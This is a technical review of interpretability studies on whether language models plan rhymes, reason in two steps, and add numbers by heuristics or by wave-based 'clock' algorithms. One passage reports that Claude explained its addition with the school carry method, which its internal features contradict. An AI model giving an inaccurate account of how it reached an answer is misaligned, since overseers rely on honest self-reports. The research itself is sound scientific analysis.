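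An even weaker possibility is that the newline contains rhyme information that nothing later uses. Ma and Rui (2026) explain in *Where's the Plan?* that if the newline attends strongly to the rhyming word before it, it will take in information about the rhyme whether or not any later step uses it. In Claude, however, changes at the newline altered the ending, so later positions do use something from there.

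The couplet also counts against the view that the model stores only a rhyming sound. "Rabbit" and "habit" share that sound, so if the model stored nothing else, suppressing "rabbit" should not change "like a starving" to "a powerful". But Claude may use both a planned word and a stored sound. The rhyming sound is also part of its graph, and replacing "-it" with "-ee" produced "chimpanzee". The model could rely on a stored sound in the half of the poems where the researchers found no planned word. That would explain why they found none just as well as a gap in the transcoder would.

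The position sweep is less informative on this point than it may seem. Jacopin discusses a reviewer's objection that such a sweep may find where a change most influences the output, which need not be where the model selects a word. Lindsey and colleagues observe that Claude often stores important information on newlines, full stops and other punctuation. If later positions routinely read information about the ending from the newline, it would be the most effective place to insert either a planned word or a rhyme cue.

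### Pre-caching and breadcrumbs

An older debate concerns why a model would have information about later words. At the newline, the model's task is to predict "His", so it is not obvious why training would produce a "rabbit" feature there. *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) distinguishes two explanations. In pre-caching, the model computes something because it will be useful later, even though it does not help with the current token. In the breadcrumbs explanation, the features that best predict the current token also happen to be useful for later ones.

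Pre-caching is possible because training adjusts the computation at each position to reduce errors at later positions as well as its own. Wu and colleagues blocked the influence of later errors, which they call myopic training. A myopic model can still use whatever earlier positions leave behind, but it has no incentive to prepare anything for later. The cost of this restriction is the myopia gap:

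myopia gap = loss of the myopic model − loss of the ordinary model

They first tried an artificial task that rewards preparation. At each position n, the model receives a random number xₙ and a switch zₙ, which is 0 or 1, and has to output

yₙ = zₙ × [sin(10xₙ₋₁) + sin(10xₙ₋₂) + … + sin(10xₙ₋₁₀)] + (1 − zₙ) × xₙ

The sine of the current number is never part of the current answer, but computing it immediately leaves less to compute later. When the switch was on 30% of the time, the error was 0.003 with ordinary training and 1.03 with myopic training, compared with 1.26 for a model that always answers 0. Probes confirmed that the ordinarily trained model computed each sine in advance.

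On natural text, the gap was much smaller. A model with GPT-2's architecture had a loss of 3.28 after ordinary training and 3.40 after myopic training, compared with 5.33 for one that could not use earlier positions. Wu and colleagues concluded that breadcrumbs explain most of what small models do, but found that pre-caching grew with scale in Pythia models of up to 2.8 billion parameters. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) also supports the breadcrumbs explanation, reporting that pre-cached features in Gemma 2 contributed less to predicting later tokens than features directly useful for the next one.

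The breadcrumbs explanation of the couplet would be that a line about a carrot is probably about a rabbit. The "rabbit" feature would then help the model start the line by indicating its subject, and be available at the end when the model needs a rhyme. The published samples make this plausible, since unsteered lines include "A rabbit's most desired habit" and "Like a rabbit, he just had to have it", where the rabbit is the subject and not the rhyme. Suppressing a rabbit feature could therefore remove "like a starving" by making an animal comparison less likely, and the model could then use the rhyming sound to arrive at "habit". This explanation works less well for the "habit" feature, since carrots have little to do with habits.

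However, the distinction between pre-caching and breadcrumbs does not match the one between planning and improvisation. If a planned word influences the line from the first word, its feature is already useful at the newline, so it can be a breadcrumb by Wu and colleagues' definition. They ask why training produced a feature, whereas the experiments on Claude show what a feature does in a particular run. Even proof that the "rabbit" feature is a breadcrumb would not settle whether the model uses it to plan.

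### What steering can force

Steering may also show what a model can be made to do without showing what it normally does. The injected words in the 25-poem test often had no connection with the rhyme. "Green" does not rhyme with "light", yet the model wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green" after the line about the moon. The 70% rate shows that a word injected at the newline tends to become the ending. This would happen if the model normally keeps a planned word there, but also if later positions use any strong signal at the newline.

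This worry is more than theoretical, because injection worked in 70% of the poems tested, while the researchers found a planned word in only about half the poems they examined. If the two sets of poems are similar, injection must sometimes have worked where the researchers would have found no planned word. Either the transcoder missed the model's own plan in those poems, or an injected word can determine the ending even when the model had no plan.

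Strong steering can also have side effects. When both candidate rhymes are suppressed, all six published sample lines begin with a lower-case word starting with "de", such as "debating", "delicious" or "delighted". Unsteered samples begin normally, with words such as "His", "A" and "Like". Losing two candidate rhymes does not explain this change, which suggests that the intervention also disturbed the choice of the first word. The samples for suppressing "rabbit" alone look normal, so this objection applies less to the change from "like a starving rabbit" to "a powerful habit".

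Suppression is better evidence of normal use than injection, because it acts on features that were already active. But setting the features to a strongly negative value pushes the model away from "rabbit" instead of just removing their effect, so setting them to zero would test more directly how much the model relies on them.

### What each reading predicts

| Reading | At the newline | In the middle of the line | At the rhyme |
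|---|---|---|---|
| A plan shapes the line | Features for particular last words are active (tested and found) | Removing a candidate brings in words that lead up to another ending (words changed; whether they lead up to it was not measured) | The removed candidate becomes rare (tested and found) |
| A stored rhyme cue | Only the sound matters (tested; particular words mattered too) | Changes at the newline have no effect until near the end (tested and contradicted in the couplet) | A new sound gives a new ending (tested and found) |
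| Pre-caching | The features do not help to predict the first word (not tested) | The features may or may not have an effect | Later positions use the features (tested and found) |
| Breadcrumbs | The features already help to predict the first word (not tested) | The features influence the subject and wording (consistent with the couplet) | Later positions use the same features again (tested and found) |
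| Steering forces the result | Changes within the normal range do little (not reported) | Words change but need not lead up to the new ending (not measured) | An injected word appears even if it does not rhyme (tested and found) |

The largest numbers concern the rhyme, where the readings agree most. The 70% result is far above chance, since few poems would otherwise end in "rabbit" or "green", but it is about equally likely under each reading. The middle of the line distinguishes the readings better, but the published evidence for it consists of one graph, one suppression experiment and a selection of sample lines.

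Maar and colleagues propose a way to measure whether a line leads up to its ending. They remove the first line of the couplet and the last word of the second, then ask the model to fill in that word. In one example, the model sees only "And stood for years, enduring every", which originally ended in "trick". If the model produces the original rhyme more often than it does for lines written to other rhymes, the earlier words were leading up to it. The same test would work on steered lines. A model given only "Illuminating the path of a lone white" should often supply "rabbit" if the injected word shaped the line, but the line would give little hint of "rabbit" if steering merely forced the last word. Because Claude 3.5 Haiku is closed, outside researchers have had to run such tests on open models, and their results disagree.

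## Rhyme planning in open models: replications that disagree

Four papers from 2026, including *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* by Michael Hanna and Emmanuel Ameisen, test whether open models plan their rhymes. The findings range from planning in every model to no trace of it at the newline. In the table, "B" stands for billion parameters.

| Study | Models | Position tested | What counted as planning | Verdict |
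|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maar and colleagues | 23 Gemma, Qwen and Llama models, 1B to 32B | Last word of the first line; newline | A change there brings in a new rhyme, and the words before the rhyme make it more likely | Planning in every model |
| Hanna and Ameisen | Five Qwen-3 models, 0.6B to 14B | End of the first line | An internal representation causes a later word and also the words that prepare for it | Forward planning in the larger models, little backward planning |
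| Ma and Rui | 14 Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 models, 0.6B to 70B | Last word of the first line; newline | Swapping in another poem's state at a position redirects the rhyme | A planning site at the newline in Gemma-3-27B only |
| Jacopin | Four Gemma, Llama and Qwen models, 0.6B to 2.6B | Every position, especially the newline | The newline has features for the coming rhyme, and changes there redirect it | Not recovered |

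### Changing the rhyme from the first line

Maar and colleagues steered with averages. For each of ten rhyme families, such as the words that rhyme with "night", they collected 105 first lines. They averaged a model's activity at the end of 85 of these lines and subtracted the average for another family:

steering vector = 1.5 × (average for the new rhyme − average for the old rhyme)

Adding this vector at one token should make the model treat a line ending in "sick" as if it ended in "pain". They tested it on the other 20 lines, with 50 completions per line, and used the layer and position that worked best in each model.

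Steering at the last word of the first line worked in all 23 models. Most produced the new rhyme about as often as they produced the correct rhyme without steering. The exceptions were Gemma3 1B and Llama 3.2 3B in their base versions (those without further training to follow instructions), which rhyme poorly anyway. Steering at the newline had a pronounced effect only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B.

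Hanna and Ameisen used transcoder features for parts of a sound, such as a vowel or a final consonant. At the end of the first line, they set the features for the original rhyme to −3 times their normal values and the features for a rhyme from another couplet to 7 times their normal values. The 8B and 14B models switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time. This is a large effect, since the 14B model finds a correct rhyme for only about 60% of lines without steering.

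Ma and Rui used activation patching on pairs of prompts that differ in the last word of the first line, such as "She felt a sudden sense of fright" and the same line ending in "fear". They copied the last word's state from one run into the other at every layer, then counted how often the second line rhymed with the word whose state they had copied. With five pairs of prompts and 20 samples for each, this happened in 59% of samples for the 1B Llama model and 90% for Gemma-3-12B, but in only 1% and 15% for the two smallest Qwen3 models.

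Results from three methods therefore indicate that the end of the first line controls the rhyme in most of these models. But this is weak evidence of planning, because the second line has to rhyme with the first line's last word whether or not the model plans. A model that improvises might look back for a rhyme only when the second line is nearly finished. If an experimenter has made "brick" resemble "rain", that model will still find the "-ain" sound there and write "pain". The result is about as likely with improvisation as with planning, so the words before the rhyme are more informative about whether the model plans.

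### Do the words in between lead up to the rhyme?

Maar and colleagues examined those words with their fill-in test, in which a model sees only the second line without its last word. In all 23 models, the word the model filled in came from the original rhyme family more often than chance, which they estimated from how often the other families turned up. The test predicted the new rhyme from steered lines nearly as well as it predicted the original rhyme from ordinary lines. For example, Gemma2 9B normally continued a line about a bird's wing with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". Steered towards "-ight", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light", where "golden" already suggests "light".

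Part of this effect could come from subject matter. First lines ending in "night" or "light" are often about darkness or brightness, and a second line on the same subject would make "light" more likely even if the model had not planned the rhyme. The steered lines are better evidence because steering leaves the wording of the first line unchanged. Still, the steering vector is an average over words such as "night", "light" and "bright", so it may carry some of their shared meaning along with their sound.

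Hanna and Ameisen got a less favourable result with a different test. They removed the last word from the original second line and the steered one, then had the models finish both while still steering towards the new rhyme. If the steered line led up to that rhyme, the models should have produced it more often after the steered line than after the original. They produced it about equally often after both. Without steering, the models completed the steered lines with the old rhyme nearly 60% of the time. In the 8B and 14B models, steering had changed the words before the rhyme more than ordinary random sampling does, but the new words were no better suited to the new rhyme.

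Weak backward planning could produce both findings, although they look contradictory because both studies include Qwen3 models. The tests differ in how much help the model gets. In Maar and colleagues' test, the unfinished line is the only clue to the rhyme, and any improvement over chance counts. Hanna and Ameisen's tests whether the words in between add anything when steering already indicates the rhyme. To use invented numbers, a line might raise the probability of an "-ight" word from 5% to 15% when the model has no other clue, which would pass the first test. If steering alone already brings the probability to 40%, the same line might raise it to only 42%, which would be hard to detect. Running both tests on the same lines would show whether any factual conflict remains.

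The two studies also agree about when the rhyme affects the line. Maar and colleagues traced the effect in Gemma2 9B to two attention heads. Throughout the second line, these heads attend to the last word of the first line and to the newline, but they contribute much only at certain points, usually towards the end of the second line. After a line about a house of "reddish brick", the model wrote "And stood for years, enduring" and finished with "every trick", or with "sun and rain" when steered. Copying just the two heads' steered activity into an unsteered run recovered 89% of the steering effect at this point, and between 59% and 93% in three other couplets.

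Hanna and Ameisen's Qwen-3 circuit also retrieves the rhyme near the end of the line. In a small minority of couplets, they found features for a specific word before the model wrote it, such as "night" features active before "in the night". When they strengthened such features while models continued simple children's stories, one story changed from "She saw a cat and started to follow it" to "She saw a cat in the night". Even in the 14B model, only about 10% of outputs contained the word, led up to it and remained coherent.

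In the open models, the clearest preparation for a rhyme covers the last few words of the line. The contrast with Claude may be smaller than it sounds, because in the rabbit couplet, the published change from "like a starving rabbit" to "a powerful habit" also begins only three words before the original rhyme.

### Planning one word ahead

The evidence for planning is stronger over shorter distances. Hanna and Ameisen gave Qwen-3 descriptions such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the model needs to write "an" if it is going to write "accountant" next. Only the 14B model wrote "an" in more than 80% of the cases that required it. The 0.6B and 1.7B models always wrote "a".

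The larger models had features for "accountant" active at "is", before "an" or "accountant" appeared. Setting such features to zero made "an" less likely in cases the model had got right. Raising them to five times their normal value made "an" much more likely in cases it had got wrong, including in the 4B and 8B models. Strengthening random features did not help. Neither change had much effect in cases that required "a". "A" is much more common in English, so a model may write it by default without using the planned noun.

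An "accountant" feature might promote "an" directly, through a learned association between the two words. To test this, Hanna and Ameisen strengthened the features while holding all the others fixed, which blocked indirect effects. This made the intervention much less effective. Much of its effect therefore passes through other features, including ones that promote a particular article.

Maar and colleagues steered models between answers such as "an elephant" and "a whale", and the article shifted along with the noun in all 23 models. A model could pick the article first and then find a noun to fit it, so they tested a similar possibility in Gemma3 27B, that the model picks a verb first and then a number to fit it. Asked how many keys are left if there were 7 and 4 were lost, the model normally continues "Now there" with "are 3". Under steering towards the answer "1", it wrote "is" in 93%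 of samples and "1" in 58%. When the researchers typed "is" into the prompt instead of steering, it never wrote "1". Steering had therefore changed the number as well as the verb. This example was favourable, though, and steering produced the target number in at most 9% of cases across the whole dataset.

The studies agree that some models represent a noun before writing the article that goes with it. They disagree about the smallest models, but they used different prompts. Maar and colleagues gave the models two worked examples, one with "a" and one with "an", and selected questions that small models could answer.

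### Readable at the newline, but rarely used

Ma and Rui compared what a probe can read at the newline with what a model uses there. They had each model complete 1,200 couplets, trained probes on 1,000 of them to predict the rhyming word from the activity at a single position, and tested the probes on the other 200. The rhyming word came an average of about eight tokens after the newline. In ordinary text, probes predicted a token eight places ahead no better than word frequencies did, but in couplets, probes at the newline did much better.

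They also did better than probes at the first word of the second line, particularly in larger models. In Gemma-3, the gap in accuracy grew from 0.11 at 1B to 0.38 at 27B. It was clearly above zero in the six models below. At every layer, Ma and Rui then copied in the newline's state from a poem with a different rhyme, and did the same for the last word of the first line.

| Model with a clear probe signal at the newline | Rhyme redirected by patching the last word | Rhyme redirected by patching the newline |
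|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 37% | 1% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 78% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |

The probe succeeded in all six models, but patching the newline redirected the rhyme in only one. A successful probe at the newline is therefore weak evidence that the model's rhyme depends on the information there.

Patching one layer at a time showed how Gemma-3-27B differs. Around layer 30 of 62, influence shifts from the last word to the newline, whose influence peaks at 63% at layer 33. This figure is uncertain because it comes from only five pairs of prompts (95% confidence interval: 48% to 78%). Steering gave the same pattern, with newline rates of 85% to 95% between layers 30 and 40.

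Ma and Rui traced most of this transfer to five attention heads in layers 28 and 30. They ran the original prompt with only the last word's state replaced and recorded each head's output at the newline. They then inserted those outputs into a normal run. Outputs from the five heads redirected 57% of lines, or 90% of the peak effect, while outputs from random sets of heads redirected none.

A near-zero effect at the newline is limited evidence, because the patch makes the newline point to one rhyme while the last word of the first line still points to another. The model follows the last word in this conflict, but a model that normally uses both positions might do the same. Maar and colleagues found that even Gemma3 27B does not need both. It still planned well when they blocked attention to either the newline or the last word, and failed only when they blocked both, although its fill-in scores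 were highest with neither blocked.

Ma and Rui's criterion also concerns only the rhyme. Their prompts included the first three words of the second line, such as "and hoped that", and they did not measure whether the words that followed led up to the new ending. A rhyming sound stored at the newline would satisfy the criterion just as a planned word would. Maar and colleagues' results partly fill this gap. When they steered at the newline in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B, the fill-in scores were comparable to those for steering at the last word. These two models are therefore the best examples among open models of a rhyme at the newline that also shapes the line.

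### Jacopin's tests, one assumption at a time

An experiment may fail to find a plan even if the model has one. Jacopin tested small models in a series of experiments that ruled out several possible reasons for such a failure, one at a time.

An earlier paper by the same author, *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (2026), shows why this was necessary. It presented results from Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B as consistent with those from Claude because steering worked at a single position in each model. But that position was the newline in Claude, several words before the rhyme, and the last token of the prompt in the small models, immediately before the rhyme. The paper's supporting analysis also read the transcoder's features from the wrong point in the network and reported three rhyme features as active, when all three were exactly zero at the right point.

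| Possible reason for finding no plan | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The plan is at another position | Steer at each token of a poem that stops just before the rhyme | An effect only at the last token or the one before it |
| The researcher chose the wrong features | Check every active feature at the newline | No more rhyme features than in the middle of a line |
| With one word to go, there is nothing to plan | Steer at the newline while the model writes the whole line | The injected word often opens the line, but the rhyme does not follow it |
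| The transcoder misses the plan | Replace the newline's whole state without using a transcoder | The donor's rhyme appears in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 normally |

The first test covered seven combinations of model, transcoder and rhyme. In only two of them did steering make the injected word likely enough to change the text, with probabilities of 0.48 and 0.85. Random features also tended to have their largest effects at the last token, though those effects were far smaller. This supports the objection that a position sweep may only show where steering has the largest effect, whichever feature is steered.

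The third test matched the conditions of the Claude experiment more closely. In Gemma 2 2B, Jacopin injected "around" at the newline, and it became the first word of the next line in 703 of 720 samples, compared with none without the injection. A typical result was "Around the town, she went about", which keeps the poem's original rhyme. So the intervention strongly affected the next word but had little influence on the end of the line.

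The number of lines with the new rhyme seemed to rise from 21 to 38, but a line that opened with "around" and repeated it at the end counted as a success. When Jacopin excluded every line containing the injected word, the increase fell from 17 to 0. This recount was not in the experiment's original plan, but the original measure didn't show a convincing effect either. The samples were large enough to detect a redirect rate of 1.3% to 6.1%, depending on the model, whereas injecting a word in Claude worked in 70% of poems.

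The last test used pairs of poems that were identical up to the final word of the third line, which sets the rhyme for the fourth. Jacopin replaced the newline's state in one poem with the state from the other, the donor, at every layer. Without the replacement, the fourth line had the right rhyme in 357 of 1,260 samples. With it, the original rhyme appeared 384 times and the donor's 11 times. If the newline alone determined the rhyme, most of the 357 should have switched to the donor's. The newline's states differed between the paired poems, so they contained information about the preceding word, but that information had no detectable effect on the rhyme.

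Features and steering strength are unlikely to explain this result, because the patch used neither. But only Gemma 2 2B rhymed reliably enough for the test, and the patch left the last word of the third line unchanged. The model could still take the rhyme directly from that word, as most of Ma and Rui's models seem to do. The test is therefore strong evidence against a plan that the model reads only from the newline, but much weaker evidence against one that it reads from the last word.

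Jacopin discusses three readings of the results:

- **Scale.** Rhyme planning at the newline may require a larger model. Nothing in these experiments tests this.
- **A plan the features miss.** The plan may take a form that the transcoders do not capture. The patching test removed the main support for this reading, at least at the newline in Gemma 2 2B.
- **Improvisation.** The model may choose the rhyme only when it reaches the end of the line. Jacopin considers this the simplest account.

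Jacopin presented improvisation as a finding in an earlier version of the paper, but changed the verdict to "not recovered" after criticism from reviewers, because failing to find a plan is only indirect evidence that there isn't one. The paper also provides no evidence about Claude, which is far larger than any of the models studied.

### What the studies disagree about

The studies' results at the newline agree more than their conclusions do. Maar et al. and Ma and Rui both found a strong effect in Gemma3 27B and little or none in the Qwen3 and Llama models they tested. Jacopin's results from smaller models fit this pattern. No model in these studies shows a clear newline effect in one experiment and none in another.

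Much of the remaining disagreement is about definitions. In the 8B Llama model, patching the last word redirected the rhyme in 79% of samples, and patching the newline did so in none. Ma and Rui conclude that such models depend on the rhyme word throughout the line and have no planning site at the newline. Maar and colleagues count the Llama models as planners because a change at the last word affects both the rhyme and the words leading up to it. Under that definition, a model can plan without a planning site at the newline, so a reader can accept both sets of measurements, and "implicit planning is universal" is compatible with "only one model plans at the newline."

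Differences in method make the sizes of the effects hard to compare. Jacopin repeated part of Maar and colleagues' experiment on three models and found that the steering vectors had a length of 4.0 in Llama 3.2 1B and 116.1 in Gemma 2 2B, so multiplying both by 1.5 changes the two models by very different amounts. Steering reduced the rhyme rate from 60% to 30% in Llama 3.2 3B but increased it by 20 percentage points in Gemma 2 2B. Jacopin steered at the same relative depth in each model, whereas Maar and colleagues chose the best layer, so these results are more relevant to comparisons between models than to Maar and colleagues' main result.

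The choice of feature can matter even more. In Qwen3-0.6B, Jacopin replaced one injected feature with another that was closer to the target word. This raised the largest increase in the word's probability from 3.5-fold to 33,860-fold. But the word was initially so unlikely that its probability still did not reach 1%, so reporting only the ratio would make this look like a dramatic success.

Model size explains some of the variation, since larger models rhyme better and score higher on most measures of planning. But size cannot explain why Gemma2 9B responds to steering at the newline while Llama-3.1-70B does not. The cause could be a difference in architecture or training, and Ma and Rui leave this open.

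It is also unclear how similar two mechanisms must be for one study to replicate another. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) separates several kinds of similarity, including whether components do the same job, occupy similar positions in the network and develop at similar points in training. Trott tested attention heads that attend to the previous token in four sizes of Pythia model, with nine random starting points for each. The heads consistently emerged after about 1,000 training steps, but their locations varied more. Trott compared locations within the network rather than tokens in a poem, but the distinction between job and location also applies to rhyme planning. A model that reads the rhyme from the last word may do the same job as one that reads it from the newline, so finding one would replicate a claim that language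 models prepare for rhymes, but not a claim that they do so at the newline.

None of the four studies reproduced the most distinctive part of the Claude result, in which features for particular words at the newline changed both the ending and the words before it. Most of the experiments concern sounds, but Maar and colleagues also tried to steer towards either "night" or "light", which rhyme. Steering at the newline changed a word's probability by at most 20 percentage points in Gemma2 9B and 50 in Gemma3 27B, a smaller effect than they achieved with rhyme families. They suggest that planning for specific words may emerge in larger models.

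In May 2026, Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* introduced a method that translates a model's activity into ordinary text. It trains one copy of the model to describe an activity vector in words and another to reconstruct the vector from that description. Applied to the carrot couplet, the method gave some evidence that Claude Opus 4.6, a newer Claude model, planned to end the line with "rabbit". According to *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, a commentary on the work, this reading came from the model's activity at the newline.

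Like a successful probe, this readout shows that information about "rabbit" is available at the newline. It may not show that the newline contains the word itself, because the describer starts as a copy of Claude and might infer "rabbit" from a vector that records only a carrot and the sound of "grab it". To tell whether Opus 4.6 uses a plan there, researchers would have to change the vector and see whether the middle of the line changes along with the rhyme.

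## Reasoning or heuristics: two-step recall, addition and Othello

Much of the disagreement about rhymes was over what counts as planning. In three other disputes, one side says a network follows an algorithm or keeps track of a situation, and the other says it uses a collection of heuristics, which are rules that each cover some cases or narrow down the answer. The tasks are naming a state capital, adding two numbers and choosing legal moves in the board game Othello. In all three, researchers have found support for both descriptions in the same network.

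### From Dallas to Austin

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It might first identify the state and then find that state's capital, or it might have learned from similar sentences in its training data to go straight from Dallas to Austin. The attribution graph that Lindsey and colleagues computed has a path from Dallas through Texas to Austin. It also has a path from the word "capital" to features that make the model say a capital, and the two paths meet at "Austin".

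The researchers tested the graph by suppressing one group of features at a time. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features became less active, the "say a capital" features barely changed, and the model named other states' capitals. Suppressing the "capital" features weakened the "say a capital" features and left the Texas features largely unchanged. When they suppressed the "say a capital" features, the model completed the sentence with something other than a capital.

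The researchers then suppressed the Texas features in the Dallas prompt and activated California features taken from a second prompt, which mentioned Oakland instead of Dallas. The model answered "Sacramento". This is the control that the experiments with "Scar" and "Simba" lacked, because merely inserting a word would have produced "California". A memorised link from Dallas to Austin would not have produced "Sacramento" either. The result is much more likely if the model can use the state to find the capital.

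Even so, Lindsey and colleagues conclude that two-step reasoning coexists with "shortcut" reasoning in this example. The swap does not show how much each contributes, because it pushed the Texas features to a negative multiple of their normal activity. Suppose, with invented numbers, that "Austin" leads its nearest rival by 6 logits, with 4 coming from the Texas features and 2 from a direct link from Dallas. Setting the Texas features to zero leaves a lead of 2, so the model still answers "Austin". Setting them to the opposite of their normal value lowers the lead by 8, to −2, so the answer changes. Someone might conclude from the first result alone that the model recalls the answer, or from the second alone that it reasons, although the mechanism is the same.

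The model therefore can't be classed as simply reasoning or recalling here. It would be more useful to measure how much of the lead depends on the Texas features, which researchers could do by setting those features to zero on many questions of this type. The share may vary. Some other swaps needed stronger injections, and the features injected in those swaps did not stand for a US state. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that such features fit less naturally into the circuit active in the original prompt.

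The contrast between reasoning and recall is also less sharp than it sounds. Ameisen and colleagues traced how their 18-layer test model completes "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of" with "basketball", which takes only one fact. "Plays" and "sport" promote features for saying a sport, "Michael Jordan" promotes features for basketball, and the two paths meet at the answer. The second half of the Dallas graph has the same shape, with Texas and "capital" meeting at "Austin". Each step of the supposed reasoning is thus recall, and the difference from ordinary recall is that the first step's result, Texas, is an input to the second.

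Lindsey and colleagues found a similar intermediate step in a medical example. They described a patient who was 30 weeks pregnant, with high blood pressure, abdominal pain and mildly raised liver enzymes, and asked Claude to name one other symptom to ask about. Claude chose visual disturbances, a sign of preeclampsia. Features for preeclampsia were active although the prompt did not contain the word. When the researchers suppressed these features, Claude instead suggested asking about decreased appetite, which fits the gallbladder and bile-duct disorders it had also represented.

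Another medical graph was harder to interpret. For a patient with swollen ankles and breathlessness, Claude suggested asking about chest pain, a good question for distinguishing two heart conditions, but the researchers could not tell whether the model had compared the two. They add that Claude seems to use many heuristics in parallel on such prompts, some less clinically sound than others. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, argue more generally that sophisticated mechanisms coexist with heuristics in these models. If so, showing that a model used reasoning or heuristics on one prompt is weak evidence about which it uses on another.

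### Two paths to 95

To add 36 and 59, schoolchildren add 6 and 9, write down 5, carry 1 and add the tens. Ameisen and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku does it differently. One path estimates the size of the answer. In it, features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 promote a feature for sums near 92. Another path finds the last digit, using features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 to promote a feature for sums ending in 5. A third path has intermediate precision. Together they promote 95. The estimate can be several units off without making the answer wrong. If it narrows the answer to the ten numbers from 88 to 97, for example, only 95 ends in 5.

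The last-digit path includes a lookup-table feature, which is active when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9. Some intermediate step of this kind is unavoidable. A feature adds up its inputs and becomes active if the total exceeds a threshold. Let p(a, b) be the total, measured from that threshold, when the two numbers are a and b. Since a and b each make a separate contribution,

p(1, 4) + p(2, 3) = p(1, 3) + p(2, 4)

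A feature for "the sum is 5" must be active for both pairs on the left, so both terms there would be positive. At least one term on the right would then also be positive, so the feature would also be active for a sum of 4 or 6. A single step therefore cannot detect a sum in general. This is true whatever method the model uses, so the mere presence of an intermediate step is not evidence for a lookup table.

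Interventions are evidence that the paths are separate. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for the final 6, the last-digit path weakened, the estimate stayed mostly intact, and the model answered 98. Suppressing the low-precision features weakened the estimate and did not affect the last-digit path. The researchers caution against reading much into specific wrong answers like 98. That answer would fit the model adding 9 to itself in the last place, but suppressing the final 9 gave 91, not the 92 that 6 + 6 would suggest.

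The answer 98 does not rule out carrying either, because 9 + 9 also carries a 1. The fact that the estimate survived is better evidence against carrying, since the tens digit should depend on the last digits if the model carries. A sharper test would replace the final 9 with a 0 and leave the estimate alone. The answer should then be 86 if the model carries, because 6 + 0 leaves nothing to carry, and 96 if the paths are separate, because that is the number ending in 6 closest to the estimate.

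Claude has not simply memorised the answer to 36 + 59. Lindsey and colleagues found that the same lookup-table feature, for numbers ending in 6 and 9, was active in other settings, including a table of astronomical measurements and a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's first volume appeared in 1960, so volume 36 appeared in 1995 (1959 + 36). Replacing the feature with one for two numbers ending in 9 changed the predicted year to 1998. The model can also use a sum as an intermediate result. For "(4 + 5) * 3", the features for 4 + 5 promote the answer 9 by default, but they also feed the computation that leads to 27.

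Claude's own explanation was wrong. When the researchers asked how it had got 95, it described the school method, including carrying the 1. Their graph for the answer 95 in that conversation contained the same kinds of features as before. Lindsey and colleagues point out that a model learns to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations in its training data, but learns to do it through a different process. We would therefore expect the same explanation however the model adds, so the explanation is little help in choosing between theories.

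### A bag of heuristics or a clock?

Nikankin and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, argue that language models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics". Each heuristic is a neuron that responds to some property of the numbers or the result. One such neuron promotes outputs such as "5", "05" and "005", and they classify it partly as a heuristic for results between 4 and 6. Many heuristics together promote the right number, so no single one has to determine it. Ameisen and colleagues consider their own findings broadly consistent with this account. They found almost no features that represent the complete answer before the last few layers.

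In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) begin with how models represent numbers. According to Ameisen and colleagues, the pair found parts of the activation space that track a number's size and its position in cycles of 2, 5, 10 and 100. Keeping only those parts preserved much of the models' performance. They explain this with a "Clock" algorithm that adds angles.

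In the cycle of 10, each number points to its last digit on a dial with ten positions, 36 degrees apart. The number 36 is at 216° and 59 is at 324°. Adding the angles gives 540°, which is a full turn plus 180°, the position of 5. A network can represent an angle by its sine and cosine and combine two angles with the identity

cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β

The model then has to combine the cycles to choose an answer. In a simplified version, the cycle of length T gives each candidate c a score of cos(360° × (95 − c)/T). A candidate at the same point on the cycle as 95 scores 1, and one at the opposite point scores −1.

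| Candidate | Cycle of 2 | Cycle of 5 | Cycle of 10 | Cycle of 100 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 4.00 |
| 85 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 3.81 |
| 96 | −1.00 | 0.31 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 1.12 |
| 90 | −1.00 | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.95 | −0.05 |

The short cycles easily rule out 96 and 90, but 85 scores almost as high as the correct answer because only the longest cycle distinguishes the two. A separate representation of size, which this score leaves out, would help. The calculation is much like Claude's two paths, since the short cycles identify the last digit, while the long cycle and the size representation give the answer's approximate size.

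The two accounts can describe the same neuron. The rule "the sum ends in 5" is a pattern that repeats every ten numbers, and any such pattern is a constant plus a combination of waves with periods of 10, 5, 10/3, 5/2 and 2. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted neurons with combinations of waves, and Ameisen and colleagues found that some important features in Claude look similar to those neurons. Similarly, one neuron in the networks that combine card shuffles could match both the coset account and the matrix account.

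Differences between models therefore cannot fully explain the dispute, because Claude alone has features that fit both descriptions. The accounts mostly describe different levels. Kantamneni and Tegmark describe how models represent numbers, Nikankin and colleagues describe what single neurons respond to, and Ameisen and colleagues describe how features influence one another. These accounts conflict only if each is supposed to be complete. Some important features in Claude, such as those for numbers beginning with 9 or 95, do not fit the waves. But a transcoder's training favours sparse features, so it may divide a smooth computation into narrow rules. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that their features may not be the most economical way to divide the computation.

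Researchers could distinguish between the accounts by recording how each neuron in one model responds to all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. They could split each response into a part that a few waves reproduce and a remainder, then remove one part at a time. Removing the remainder should cause few errors if the model adds using only the clock, but should cause errors on particular groups of sums, such as those in the nineties, if it also uses other rules. The experiment would not favour either account for last-digit rules, because waves can describe those rules exactly and the accounts then differ only in wording.

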